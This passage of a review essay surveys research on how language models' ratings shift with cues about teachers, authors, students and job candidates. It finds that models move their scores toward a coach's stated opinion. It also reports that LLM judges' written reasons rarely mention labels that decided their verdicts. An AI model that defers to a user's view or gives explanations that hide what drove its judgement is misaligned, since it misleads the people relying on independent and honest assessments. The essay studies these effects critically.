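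The 1.48-point shift is the largest in points, but it covers only about a quarter of the range of its 1-to-7 scale. For remediation, which is rated from 1 to 3, the same cue moved Gemini's average by 1.01 points, about half the range.

On the three CLASS items, all seven models gave higher ratings with the favourable versions of the experience, formal education and certification cues than with the unfavourable ones, and all 63 differences were statistically significant. Imprecision ratings were usually lower with the favourable versions, which also favours the better-qualified teacher. Educational attainment had a much smaller effect, never changing a CLASS rating by more than 0.24. Its unfavourable version still says the teacher has a certificate, whereas those of the other three cues describe someone who lacks a basic qualification or has never taught mathematics before. This suggests that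 much of the effect of those three cues comes from their unfavourable versions, though sensitivity alone cannot confirm it.

The gap between two runs with no cue was at most 0.05 on classroom management, but it reached 0.19 for the smaller Llama on instructional dialogue. Of the 49 no-cue comparisons, 3 were significant, about as many as chance would produce, though all 3 came from Claude. An effect of half a point is much larger than this run-to-run noise, but Claude's 0.10 effect for educational attainment is not, even though the paper marks it as significant.

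Effects on the student reasoning ratings were smaller and less consistent. Experience moved GPT-5's average by 0.01 and Gemini's by 0.18, and only 9 of the 21 differences for experience, formal education and certification were significant. The shorter scale explains only part of this, because remediation and explanations have the same scale, and Gemini's shifts for formal education were 1.01 on remediation and 0.66 on explanations but 0.23 on student reasoning. The effects were probably smaller because the student reasoning item is about what the students do, such as making conjectures or challenging a claim, so a sentence about the teacher's qualifications is less relevant to it.

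Some of the effects are small because the model could hardly rate lessons at all. Without a cue, the larger Qwen gave every lesson the same score for imprecision, and no cue moved its average by more than 0.01 points. The smaller Llama likewise gave all 669 lessons the same score for explanations without a cue, but cues about the teacher's experience, formal education and certification still moved its average by 0.15 to 0.19 points.

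### When the prompt includes an opinion

GPT-5's average rating differed by 2.82 points between prompts in which a coach says they would rate the lesson 7 and prompts in which the coach says 1. That is almost half the six-point gap between the coach's ratings. Claude's average differed by 1.59 points and Gemini's by 0.70. Ratings of student reasoning also shifted with these prompts, by at least one point on a two-point range for both GPT-5 and Gemini.

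This is less clearly an error than the influence of qualifications. A coach who has seen a lesson and rates it 7 has given some evidence that it was good, and a human colleague asked for a second opinion might reasonably take that into account. But the prompt asks for a rating based on the transcript, and a model that moves its rating halfway towards the coach's is of little use to a district that wants an independent check on its coaches.

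GPT-5 probably did more than copy the coach's score. Its average rating for imprecision was 1.11 points lower when the coach gave the lesson the top score of 3. Unless Nam and Demszky reversed the scores for this item, the model seems to have treated the 3 as praise for the lesson and therefore rated the teacher's language as more precise.

The asker's role had a weaker effect. GPT-5 rated a lesson 0.24 to 0.36 points higher on the CLASS items when the teacher asked about it than when a coach did, and for the larger Qwen the difference was 0.41 to 0.57. Claude, the smaller Qwen and both Llamas showed no consistent effect. Sycophancy is one possible explanation, but the two prompts also differ in purpose. The coach wants to help teachers improve their instruction, and that goal could lead a model to read the lesson more critically whoever is asking.

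### White women rated lower

The demographic result conflicts with the labels. On the three CLASS items, Nam and Demszky compared all seven models' ratings of a white woman teacher with their ratings of Black, Asian and Pacific Islander men and women. The white woman got the lower average in 121 of the 126 comparisons. The gaps were between 0.06 and 0.30 points for GPT-5 and reached 0.68 for the smaller Llama.

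Race seems to matter more than gender. Except in Gemini, whose figures have a problem discussed below, men and women of the same race usually got similar ratings, and the white woman was rated below minority women as well as minority men. The comparison with women is less confounded, because Demszky and Hill's anonymised transcripts replace names with labels such as "Mrs. H", and a cue that the teacher is a man will contradict some of these labels.

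Human observers tend to err in the other direction on race. Grissom and Bartanen (2021), in *Potential Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations*, analysed about 460,000 yearly records of teachers' observation ratings in Tennessee. White teachers scored 0.15 standard deviations above Black teachers on average, and women scored 0.30 above men. The gaps persisted after they accounted for students' test gains and attendance, which they interpret as consistent with bias. A model that had only learned to reproduce human observers' ratings would therefore favour the white woman.

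One possible explanation is that training models not to disparage minorities also led them to give higher ratings whenever a prompt mentions a minority teacher. Another is that the models apply a lower standard to Black teachers, so an ordinary lesson earns a higher score. In that case, the higher score could still reflect prejudice. A specific stereotype, such as that Black men are strict disciplinarians, fits less well, because the same pattern appears for women and in ratings of instructional dialogue and positive climate.

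The wording could also be responsible. Since most American teachers are white women, people seldom have a reason to mention it, and when they do, criticism may often follow. The models could have learned to associate the description with criticism from ordinary text, even if they don't associate any group with better or worse teaching.

Comparing each profile's rating with the no-cue rating would help separate these explanations. Minority teachers scoring above the no-cue rating would suggest overcorrection or lower expectations, while a white woman scoring below it would suggest an effect of the wording. The published comparisons are all between two profiles, so they don't show which explanation is right.

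### Figures that do not add up

Gemini's demographic results are inconsistent with one another. Each sensitivity is a difference between two averages, so two of them determine a third:

(Asian man − Asian woman) = (white woman − Asian woman) − (white woman − Asian man)

On classroom management, Gemini rated the white woman 0.14 below both the Asian woman and the Asian man. The Asian man and woman should therefore have the same average, but the reported gap between them is 1.15 points. For Black teachers, the implied gap is 0.17 and the reported gap is 1.01. On student reasoning, where scores can differ by at most two points, the implied gap between Asian men and women is −0.10 and the reported gap is −1.57. For the other six models, the reported gender gaps on classroom management are within 0.15 of the implied ones.

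Random variation between runs cannot explain this, since Gemini's two no-cue averages on classroom management differed by only 0.03. Some replies may have been missing, so that different comparisons covered different lessons, or some results may have been mislabelled. The figures do not show which rows are wrong. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that Gemini favours Asian men over Asian women, and its comparisons with the white woman are also doubtful.

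The main demographic finding holds without Gemini. In the other six models, the white woman received the lower average rating in 106 of 108 comparisons and tied in the other two. Gemini produced the three remaining exceptions, all in comparisons with a Pacific Islander man.

The paper has smaller discrepancies elsewhere. In the main results, the larger Llama rated classroom management 0.16 points lower when a teacher asked about their own lesson. In the table of prompting experiments, the same model with the same default prompt rated it 0.19 points higher, and the paper marks both results as significant. GPT-5's sensitivity to experience when rating explanations is 0.12 in one place and 0.32 in another. A single small effect is therefore weak evidence, even if it is marked significant. A pattern that recurs across many models and items, like the effect of experience, is much stronger evidence.

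The same check isn't possible for Gemini's shift of 1.48 on formal education, because that cue has only one pair of versions. The other six models all shifted in the same direction, by 0.50 to 0.93, so the effect is real even if Gemini's figure is wrong.

### How accurate the ratings were

Without any cue, the commercial models ranked lessons moderately well. GPT-5's rank correlation with the experts ranged from 0.20 on imprecision to 0.57 on student reasoning, and was 0.43 on classroom management. Wang and Demszky tested GPT-3.5 on the same seven items in 2023. With a similar prompt, its correlation was 0.35 on classroom management and between −0.01 and 0.17 on the other six. The two studies used different samples, and Nam and Demszky's has a higher share of extreme lessons, but the improvement is too large and appears on too many items for the sampling difference to explain all of it.

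GPT-5's 0.57 is also higher than the 0.29 Hardy reports between human observers on student reasoning. This does not mean GPT-5 is the better observer, because Hardy did not limit his sample to lessons with especially high or low scores.

In Nam and Demszky's results, all three commercial models agreed with the experts more closely on classroom management and positive climate than on instructional dialogue. *I code or AI code* (2026), a comparison of AI and human CLASS scores in early childhood classrooms, hypothesised instead that the two would agree on instructional support. It treated agreement on emotional support and classroom organisation as uncertain because a transcript may only partly capture them.

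The models that ranked lessons best did not always have the smallest errors. On classroom management, Gemini had the best rank correlation of the seven models (0.45) but the worst root mean squared error (1.94). On instructional dialogue, Claude had a rank correlation of 0.27, but its error (2.17) was larger than that of the retrained Qwen, which gave a constant rating.

Agreement with the experts may not be the right target either. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate NCTE lessons on the same seven items. The models' ratings were more like one another's than like the experts'. Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the classrooms where students learned most, and in many cases they were worse. Students' test gains are a noisy measure of teaching, as Hardy and Kim acknowledge. Still, a model with a higher correlation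 in Nam and Demszky's data is better at reproducing observers' scores but may not be better at judging teaching.

### Whether sensitivity grows with capability

Nam and Demszky conclude that more capable models are not more robust, and that the commercial models are often more sensitive than the small ones. They suggest that a stronger model is better at finding and using details in its prompt, including details it should ignore. Their main example is teacher experience, which moved Gemini's rating of classroom management by 1.06 points and the two Llama models' ratings by less than 0.4.

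The table below shows sensitivity and accuracy together. The first column gives the sensitivity of classroom management ratings to the teacher's experience. The other columns are averages over the three CLASS items, and "qualifications" combines experience, formal education, certification and educational attainment.

| Model | Experience | Qualifications | Stated rating | Rank correlation with experts | RMSE |
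|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 0.36 | 1.41 |
| Gemini | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Claude | 0.66 | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 1.53 |
| Llama 8B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 1.61 |

In the table, a model's sensitivity to qualifications has little relation to its capability. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity to qualifications is 0.04 across all seven models. GPT-5 and Gemini rank lessons about equally well, but Gemini is the most sensitive to qualifications and GPT-5 the least. For experience alone, GPT-5's sensitivity is 0.37, within the small models' range of 0.36 to 0.42. Size also makes little difference within a model family. The larger Llama is somewhat less sensitive than the smaller one, and the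 two Qwen models are almost the same.

A coach's stated rating, by contrast, sways the three commercial models most, GPT-5 by a wide margin, and the rank correlation between susceptibility and accuracy is 0.71. This fits Nam and Demszky's explanation better, though the models could also defer to the user because of how each company trains them to be helpful.

Seven models are too few to establish a trend, and the commercial ones differ from the rest in much more than capability. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite are the lighter models in their developers' ranges, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5. But the results do show that accuracy can't be relied on as a safeguard against bias. Gemini had the highest rank correlation of the seven on classroom management, but its ratings on that item also depended most on the teacher's experience.

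## Experiments on hate speech, grading, peer review and judging

In the classroom experiment, sentences about a teacher's training moved the ratings in the expected direction in all seven models, while race moved them in the opposite direction to the usual human bias. Similarly, in experiments on other kinds of text, cues about status, such as an author's education or university, usually help the higher-status person. Cues about race and gender can help either group, depending on the task, and sometimes have no measurable effect.

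### Hate speech and a stated ethnicity

Malik and colleagues took 3,000 statements from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and made ten altered copies of each. Five copies began with "The [ethnicity] person said", each naming a different ethnicity, and the other five were in dialect. The table gives the percentage of statements whose label changed from the original, in either direction.

| Model and cue | African American | British | Indian | Jamaican | Singaporean |
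|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, stated | 24.0 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, dialect | 14.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 12.1 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3-70B, stated | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, dialect | 10.1 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, stated | 13.3 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, dialect | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo, stated | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
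| GPT-4-turbo, dialect | 8.5 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 10.5 |

These figures come from the 2024 version of the paper, and the models are old, since the researchers queried them in May and June of that year. In the version published in November 2025, Malik and colleagues test three large language models and one smaller one. They again find that dialect changes more labels than a stated ethnicity does, that the rate varies with the ethnicity, and that larger models change their labels less often.

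The added words turn every statement into reported speech, so comparing the versions for two ethnicities is a safer way to measure the effect of ethnicity than comparing either version with the original. Because there are only two labels, a statement whose label flips from the original in the African American version but not in the Singaporean version must have different labels in those two versions. Llama-3-8B's flip rates were 24.0% for the African American version and 12.4% for the Singaporean version, so at least 11.6% of the 3,000 statements (348) got a different label when only the named ethnicity changed. The same calculation for GPT-4-turbo gives at least 15 statements. The true number could be higher, but the added words alone could also explain most of GPT-4-turbo's flips.

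Malik and colleagues also checked whether the same statements flipped under different ethnicities. The overlap was greater when the prompt stated the ethnicity than when the text was in dialect. This suggests some borderline statements flip easily, whichever ethnicity the prompt states.

The 2024 version gives conflicting accounts of which labels flip more often. According to the introduction, labels that start as "not hateful" do. According to the results section, these labels mostly stay the same in the two strongest models, while "hateful" labels change to "not hateful" in most models. The comparison between groups is clearer. Models were more likely to label harmless statements "hateful" in the African American and Jamaican versions than in the others. For hateful statements, labels flipped more often in the British, Indian and Singaporean dialects. A moderation system with this pattern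 would delete more harmless posts by the first two groups and let through more hateful posts by the other three.

### When a model writes the dialect

The dialect rows are harder to interpret because a language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote the dialect versions. Malik and colleagues, who include native speakers of the dialects, checked random samples and judged that the rewriting preserved the meaning. But the model at first refused to rewrite hateful text. They added instructions to get around this, but 372 of the 15,000 rewrites were still refusal messages and another 12 were nonsense.

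If a classifier receives a polite refusal in place of a hateful statement, it will correctly answer "not hateful", and the comparison will count this as a flip. Refusals make up 2.5% of the rewrites, and GPT-4-turbo's average flip rate for dialect is 9.6%, so refusals could account for up to a quarter of its flips if they stayed in the test.

Softened rewrites could explain more of the changed labels. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human labels on 99% of the original statements, so when it labels a rewrite differently from the original, the rewrite may be less hateful. British English flipped more of GPT-4-turbo's labels than African American or Jamaican English did, which is hard to explain by prejudice against low-status speech alone. GPT-4-turbo may treat threats as milder when they are in British English, or Llama-3-8B may have written milder threats when asked to sound British. The experiment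 can't separate these explanations.

Rules are a safer way to produce dialect because they change the grammar in a fixed way and leave any threat in the text intact. *DIA-HARM* (2026), a benchmark for disinformation detectors, uses linguists' rules to turn standard American English into 50 other varieties. However, grammar is only part of how people speak.

The 24.0% figure therefore deserves more trust than the 8.5% figure. It measures the effect of adding words to an unchanged statement, and the choice of ethnicity alone changed the label of at least 11.6% of the statements. The 8.5% figure combines the effect of dialect with the effects of anything else the rewriting changed.

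### Labels on the author of an answer

In their judging experiment, Marioriyad and colleagues asked a model to choose the better of two texts, each accompanied by a sentence about its author. They then swapped the sentences and asked again. This controls for wording, because both prompts contain the same words and differ only in which sentence accompanies which text.

The judging experiment used 100 pairs of answers that Reddit users had written to factual questions on the forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories. Six models served as judges. The table shows how four of them judged the stories. A figure of 65 for education means that the judge picked the first story 65 percentage points more often when its author was labelled "educated" and the other author "uneducated" than when the labels were swapped.

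| Preference | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated over uneducated | 8 | 19 | 65 | 46 |
| Old over young | 8 | 7 | 29 | 15 |
| Male over female | −2 | 1 | −6 | −2 |
| Black over White | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Education had by far the largest effect of the four. The education label determined the outcome of at least 65 of the 100 comparisons for Claude 3 Haiku and at least 74 for Qwen3-235B. One could defend some deference to education on factual questions, where the judge may be unable to check an answer and an educated author is more likely to be right. It is much harder to defend for a story of a few hundred words, which the judge can read in full.

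Gender shifts ranged from about −6 to +4 points across all six judges and both kinds of text. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively neutral on gender and ethnicity, but their sample is too small to rule out a modest bias. The published figures don't show how many verdicts changed to produce Llama's 8-point preference for Black authors. If eight changed, all in favour of the Black author, the result would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. If 14 changed in favour and 6 against, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine.

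The judges also had to give a short reason for each verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues measured the share of these reasons that mentioned the label, which they call the cue acknowledgment rate. For stories, Claude 3 Haiku mentioned education in 1.5% of its reasons, although the label had decided most of its verdicts. None of the six judges mentioned the author's age when judging stories, and none mentioned gender in either task.

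On factual questions, the author's education appeared in 76% of Qwen3-235B's reasons and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's, but in at most 7% of those from each of the other four judges. Ethnicity also appeared in 46% and 25% of the first two judges' reasons, respectively, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved their verdicts by only −3 and 0 points. The reasons a judge gives can therefore omit a label that affects its verdicts or include one that makes no difference to the overall result.

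An audit that relied on a judge's explanations would miss most of the education effect. The omission doesn't show concealment, because the prompt asked why the chosen text was better, and the author's schooling is not a property of the text. Even a judge that could report its own influences accurately might have left it out.

### Universities on a manuscript

Status has a much smaller effect in peer review, at least in one older model. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), each under the name of a single invented author. They used 40 names, which suggested the author's gender and race, and four universities: two with high prestige (Harvard and Stanford) and two with low prestige in the same states (Bridgewater State University and California State University, Stanislaus).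 The model saw every combination of paper, name and university 50 times for each of five tasks, which included giving a quality score as an editor and a recommendation as a reviewer. Including some anonymous versions, it produced 402,500 responses.

Papers from the less prestigious universities got editor scores about 1.0% lower and reviewer scores about 0.6% lower. Reviewers recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, versus 6.7% overall, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The lower editor scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

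The average effects of gender and race were 0.3% or less. The average for gender was small partly because two opposite gaps offset each other. Compared with men at the same universities, women at the less prestigious universities tended to get more recommendations to reject, while women at Harvard and Stanford tended to get fewer. The difference between the two gaps, 1.6 percentage points, is significant after the correction, although neither gap is significant alone.

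Naming any author helped a manuscript more than the author's prestige did. Manuscripts with a name and university had a rejection rate 1.7 points lower than anonymous ones. The penalty for low prestige was only half a point, so an author at Bridgewater State probably still did better than an anonymous one. Howell and colleagues recommend anonymous review, which would remove Harvard authors' advantage but might also make the model stricter with everyone.

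Removing authors' names may not make a paper anonymous. GPT-4o-mini could tell from the text who wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data included earlier drafts or press coverage. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

These effects may be larger on real submissions. All ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection, and a small change in score seldom changes the outcome for a paper that is clearly good enough.

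Howell and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to invent CVs for the same authors. It gave tenure (a permanent academic post) to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women, compared with actual rates of 53.7% and 40.8% among full-time American faculty. Since a different model did the reviewing, this isn't direct evidence about the reviewer's assumptions. Still, it suggests that a stereotype can strongly affect the careers a model invents while having very little effect on how it judges a manuscript.

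### Style in student answers

Grading experiments can vary a student's writing style without describing the student. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammatical mistakes, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded every version from 1 to 10, under instructions not to penalise grammar, writing style, informal language or non-standard English.

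For essays, both models took off marks for all three changes.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Across the twelve conditions in mathematics and programming, the only significant penalty was the 0.40 points Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the bias is greater when the task is more subjective.

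The mathematics results are weak support for this. Both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for a style bias to show, and their scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen). Programming is a fairer comparison, because both models' scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human ones. The style penalties there were still close to zero.

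Content is also easier to hold fixed in programming than in an essay. "Subtract 5 from both sides" means the same in slang, but an argument about social policy can lose precision when rewritten casually. The researchers wrote the informal versions themselves and gave each question one human score, rather than one for each version. A human grader with the same instructions might therefore also have marked the informal essays slightly lower, though probably not two points lower out of ten.

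It is unclear how much of the penalty is social. Non-native phrasing is an implicit cue to a student's background, but the models penalised informal language more, and almost any student might use it. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models associate informality with poor writing because so much of the good writing in their training data is formal. If so, the models are marking down a style rather than a group, though students who mostly write in that style would still lose marks.

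### Feedback for a labelled student

A model can also treat two students differently without giving them different scores. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. The prompt sometimes included a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation".

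The comments changed in ways that match common stereotypes. For students described in the prompt as having a learning disability, the models used words such as "great", "easier", "shorter" and "simpler" more often, and words such as "reasoning", "support" and "analysis" less often. For English learners, they focused on spelling, verbs and vocabulary. They did much the same for Hispanic students, although the prompt contained no information about their English. Comments to Black students focused more on their "powerful" personal experience and less on evidence and claims. GPT-3.5 told a student described as female that community service could benefit "girls like us".

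Tan and colleagues measured the change by picking the 20 words that most distinguished each group's feedback and calculating what share of the feedback those words made up. The share rose from 3.3% without the label to 6.6% with it for learning disability, from 1.0% to 2.9% for Black students, and only from 6.1% to 6.7% for female students. These increases somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers chose the words for being common in the same feedback in which they then counted them. The ranking of the groups and the words themselves are more informative than the exact percentages.

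Labelling a student White also raised the share of words typical of feedback for Black students by about a third compared with no label, so a White profile is not a neutral baseline.

Some tailoring is reasonable here. A teacher who knows that a student has a learning disability may well break a suggestion into smaller steps, and the prompt told the models to address the student's needs. The same information would be spurious if the task were to score the essay. Race is much harder to justify as a reason for different comments or scores.

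### Job candidates who disclose a disability

Disability affects which job candidate a model chooses. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias in LLM-Driven Candidate Selection*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) presented five models with three candidates of the same name, gender and race. One said they had or had once had a disability, another said they had not, and the third preferred not to answer. The researchers told the models that all three had similar qualifications, education and experience, and asked for the most suitable one.

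All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often in each of 16 occupations. The researchers had picked occupations in which people with and without disabilities have similar employment rates, to give the models less reason to treat disability as relevant. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to say whether they had a disability over the one with a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the opposite.

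This method is good at detecting a preference but poor at measuring its strength. The candidates are identical apart from the disclosure, so a fair model would have to pick at random. A model with a very slight preference might pick the same candidate every time, even if it would give all three the same score on a scale of 1 to 10. With about 102,000 samples, almost any imbalance is also statistically significant.

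The models' explanations are more revealing than the significance tests. Mistral wrote that a candidate without a disability had presumably built a career without needing accommodations, and might be more adaptable and confident. Nothing in the profiles supports this. Mistral also named the cue openly, which judges rarely did in the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues. Those judges could always point to something in the two texts, whereas the disclosure was the only difference between the candidates here, so there was little else to cite.

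When all the candidates had a disability and differed in gender, every model except Qwen clearly preferred women. Qwen had no significant preference in four occupations. Race had less consistent effects. Gemma most often chose Hispanic candidates when the profiles didn't mention disability, and White candidates when every profile disclosed a disability.

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) measured harmful language in what six models wrote about disabled job candidates, including tokenism and portraying disabled people as inspirational or superhuman. The 2,820 hiring scenarios combined disability with gender, nationality and caste. Tokenism rose sharply when a disabled candidate was also a woman or from a marginalised caste. These kinds of language can sound complimentary, so a model could praise a disabled candidate and still rank them lower.

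### Why the favoured group changes

Howell and colleagues propose that developers have trained their models to avoid bias about race and gender, but not about institutional prestige. In support, they cite a hiring audit in which frontier models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. But they also cite an audit of GPT models as mortgage advisers, in which the models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones.

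The proposal fits the judging experiment well, since education moved the verdicts far more than gender or ethnicity did. It also fits the classroom experiment, where better-qualified teachers got higher ratings but White women did not. It fits the results on disability less well. Developers have as much reason to prevent discrimination against disabled people as against women, yet all five models in the hiring experiment put the disabled candidate behind the one without a disability. Training may have covered disability less thoroughly, or the models may treat it as information about what a candidate can do, more like a credential than like race. None of these experiments compares a model before and after the relevant training, so the proposal remains a conjecture.

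The format of the question also matters. When asked to choose between a man and a woman with the same qualifications, Mistral picked the woman and explained that a female perspective would add to diversity. That reason can't apply when a model scores a single manuscript, and in the peer-review experiment the editor gave women slightly lower scores.

Malik and colleagues compare a stated ethnicity with no stated ethnicity, while Marioriyad and colleagues compare Black with White authors. A model that reacted the same way to every mention of race would look biased in the first experiment and neutral in the second.

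Whether a group counts as favoured can also depend on the outcome considered. In the feedback experiment, the models gave Black and disabled students more praise, which favoured them if tone alone is considered. But the models also gave these students less criticism that could help them improve, so Tan and colleagues treat the difference as a harm. A higher score for a minority teacher can likewise be read as either favourable or harmful.

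Finally, some of the disagreement may be noise. On medical exam questions, Yang and colleagues found that changing a patient's gender altered the answers about as often as a paraphrase did, so two medical studies with different wording could easily report opposite biases. Noise could also explain the gender effects in judging and peer review, but the effects of education on judges and of informal language on essay marks are too large and consistent for that.

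### Whether larger models are steadier

Malik and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. The evidence is strong for stated ethnicity, where the flip rate averaged over the five ethnicities was 18.1% in the smaller Llama and 3.3% in the larger one. The two models were almost equally accurate on the original statements (95% and 96%), so poor classification alone doesn't explain the smaller model's instability. For dialect, the average flip rate fell only from 13.7% to 11.1%, and it hardly changed for British English.

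Larger models had no such advantage in the judging experiment. Among the three judges whose weights are public, the effect of education on story verdicts rose with size, from 35 points in Gemma (27 billion parameters) to 46 in Llama (70 billion) and 74 in Qwen (235 billion). The three models come from different developers, so size may not be the cause. In the classroom experiment, size made little difference within a model family.

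The results probably disagree because hate speech usually has a clear answer and story quality doesn't. A label flips only if the cue moves the model across the boundary between "hateful" and "not hateful". A model with high confidence in its label is far from that boundary, and larger models are more often both confident and correct. Even a capable model is near the boundary when it compares two good stories, so a cue with a small effect can change its verdict. The other results mostly fit this explanation. In the judging experiment, the average shift across all cues was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, and Jadhav and colleagues found large style penalties in essays but hardly any in programming. GPT-4o is an exception, because education moved its verdicts on the same stories by only 8 points.

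Nearly all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by labelling work as the judge's own or another model's. Each judge rated sets of 20 story elements that language models had picked from a fixed list of 200. The models wrote no text, so the judges could not recognise any model's writing style. The prompt described each set as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", and this description was false half the time.

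All ten judges gave higher average scores to sets with the first label. The gap was between 0.29 and 0.57 points on a 7-point scale, depending on the criterion, and was about the same whether the label was true or false. A teacher's stated experience moved GPT-5's ratings of instructional dialogue by a similar amount, 0.41 points. Models from 2026 therefore still change their scores in response to a statement about who produced the work. The label concerns a machine's authorship and not anyone's social identity, so the result doesn't show how these models would treat a Black author or a disabled candidate.

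## Studies of real speakers and writers from different groups

Most of the experiments so far change either a sentence about the author or the wording of the text. Researchers can also collect unaltered text from people whose group is on record and compare a model's errors between groups.

This design is more realistic because a model that marks essays by non-native speakers, for example, receives their actual grammar and arguments, not an imitation by a researcher or another model. But one group may also write better essays on average, so researchers have to compare the model's scores with those of human markers. If those markers are biased, the comparison will make a fair model look biased and hide the bias of a model that shares theirs.

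### Guessing a writer's background from an essay

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o can infer a writer's demographics from an essay, and whether it scores less accurately when it can. They used 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which trained raters had scored from 1 to 6. In separate sessions, given only the essay, GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether English was the writer's first language, and scored the essay.

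GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about gender for 92% of the essays and was correct for 92% of the rest. It almost always gave an answer about first language, and was correct 82% of the time on average across six essay topics. Native speakers wrote 90% of the essays, and a program that always answered "native" would have been correct more often than GPT-4o on five of the six topics. GPT-4o did better than such a program only on distance learning (86% against 75%), where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

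When GPT-4o had guessed a writer's language background correctly, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. When it had guessed wrongly or not at all, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. These are absolute errors, so they don't show whether the marks were too high or too low. Errors were about 0.06 points larger for girls than for boys, whether or not the model had guessed their gender.

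This does not show that recognising non-native writers caused the larger errors, because sorting the essays by whether the guess was right also sorts them by language. In the correctly identified essays, the English looks like that of the writer's own group, so the two groups' English differs a great deal. In the misidentified essays, it looks like the other group's. A model that responded only to grammar, without inferring who the writer was, could therefore produce the same pattern.

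The result also depends heavily on one topic, because 374 of the 561 non-native writers wrote about distance learning. For compulsory extracurricular activities, the pattern reversed, and the correctly identified non-native writers had smaller errors than the native ones.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) found a more consistent gap in 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Speakers of 11 languages wrote 1,100 essays per language, and official raters had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Gayed scored them with a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 other essays. Within every band, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish averaged higher scores than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the difference was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for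 high ones and 0.21 for low ones. The model placed 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

The mix of languages in the fine-tuning data does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

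Gayed could not rule out a real difference in quality within the medium band, which runs from 2.5 to 3.5. A group with more essays in the high band probably also has more near the top of the medium one. If each group's true scores follow a bell curve that fits its share of essays in the three bands, the European essays in the medium band should be about 0.1 points better on average, which is roughly a third of the observed gap. Mistakes by the official raters could explain some of the rest, since a medium rating is more likely to be an underestimate when the writer comes from the stronger group, and bias could explain the remainder.

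### Labels for team conversations

Sorting messages into categories leaves less room for a general impression of the writer to affect the result than marking an essay does. In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort 8,479 chat messages into five categories, such as sharing information and acknowledging a partner. The messages came from teams of four working on a number puzzle, choosing a flat or negotiating the plan for a fundraising event. Two people had also coded every message, one of them an expert whose codes served as the standard.

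Neither gender nor race had a significant overall effect on how often GPT-4o agreed with the expert, but on the negotiation task, agreement was significantly lower for Black participants than for White ones. The table shows agreement on that task as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Participants | Two human coders | GPT-4o and the expert | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
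| White | 0.488 | 0.605 | 1,795 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.435 | 253 |
| Hispanic | 0.405 | 0.572 | 106 |
| Asian | 0.634 | 0.476 | 176 |

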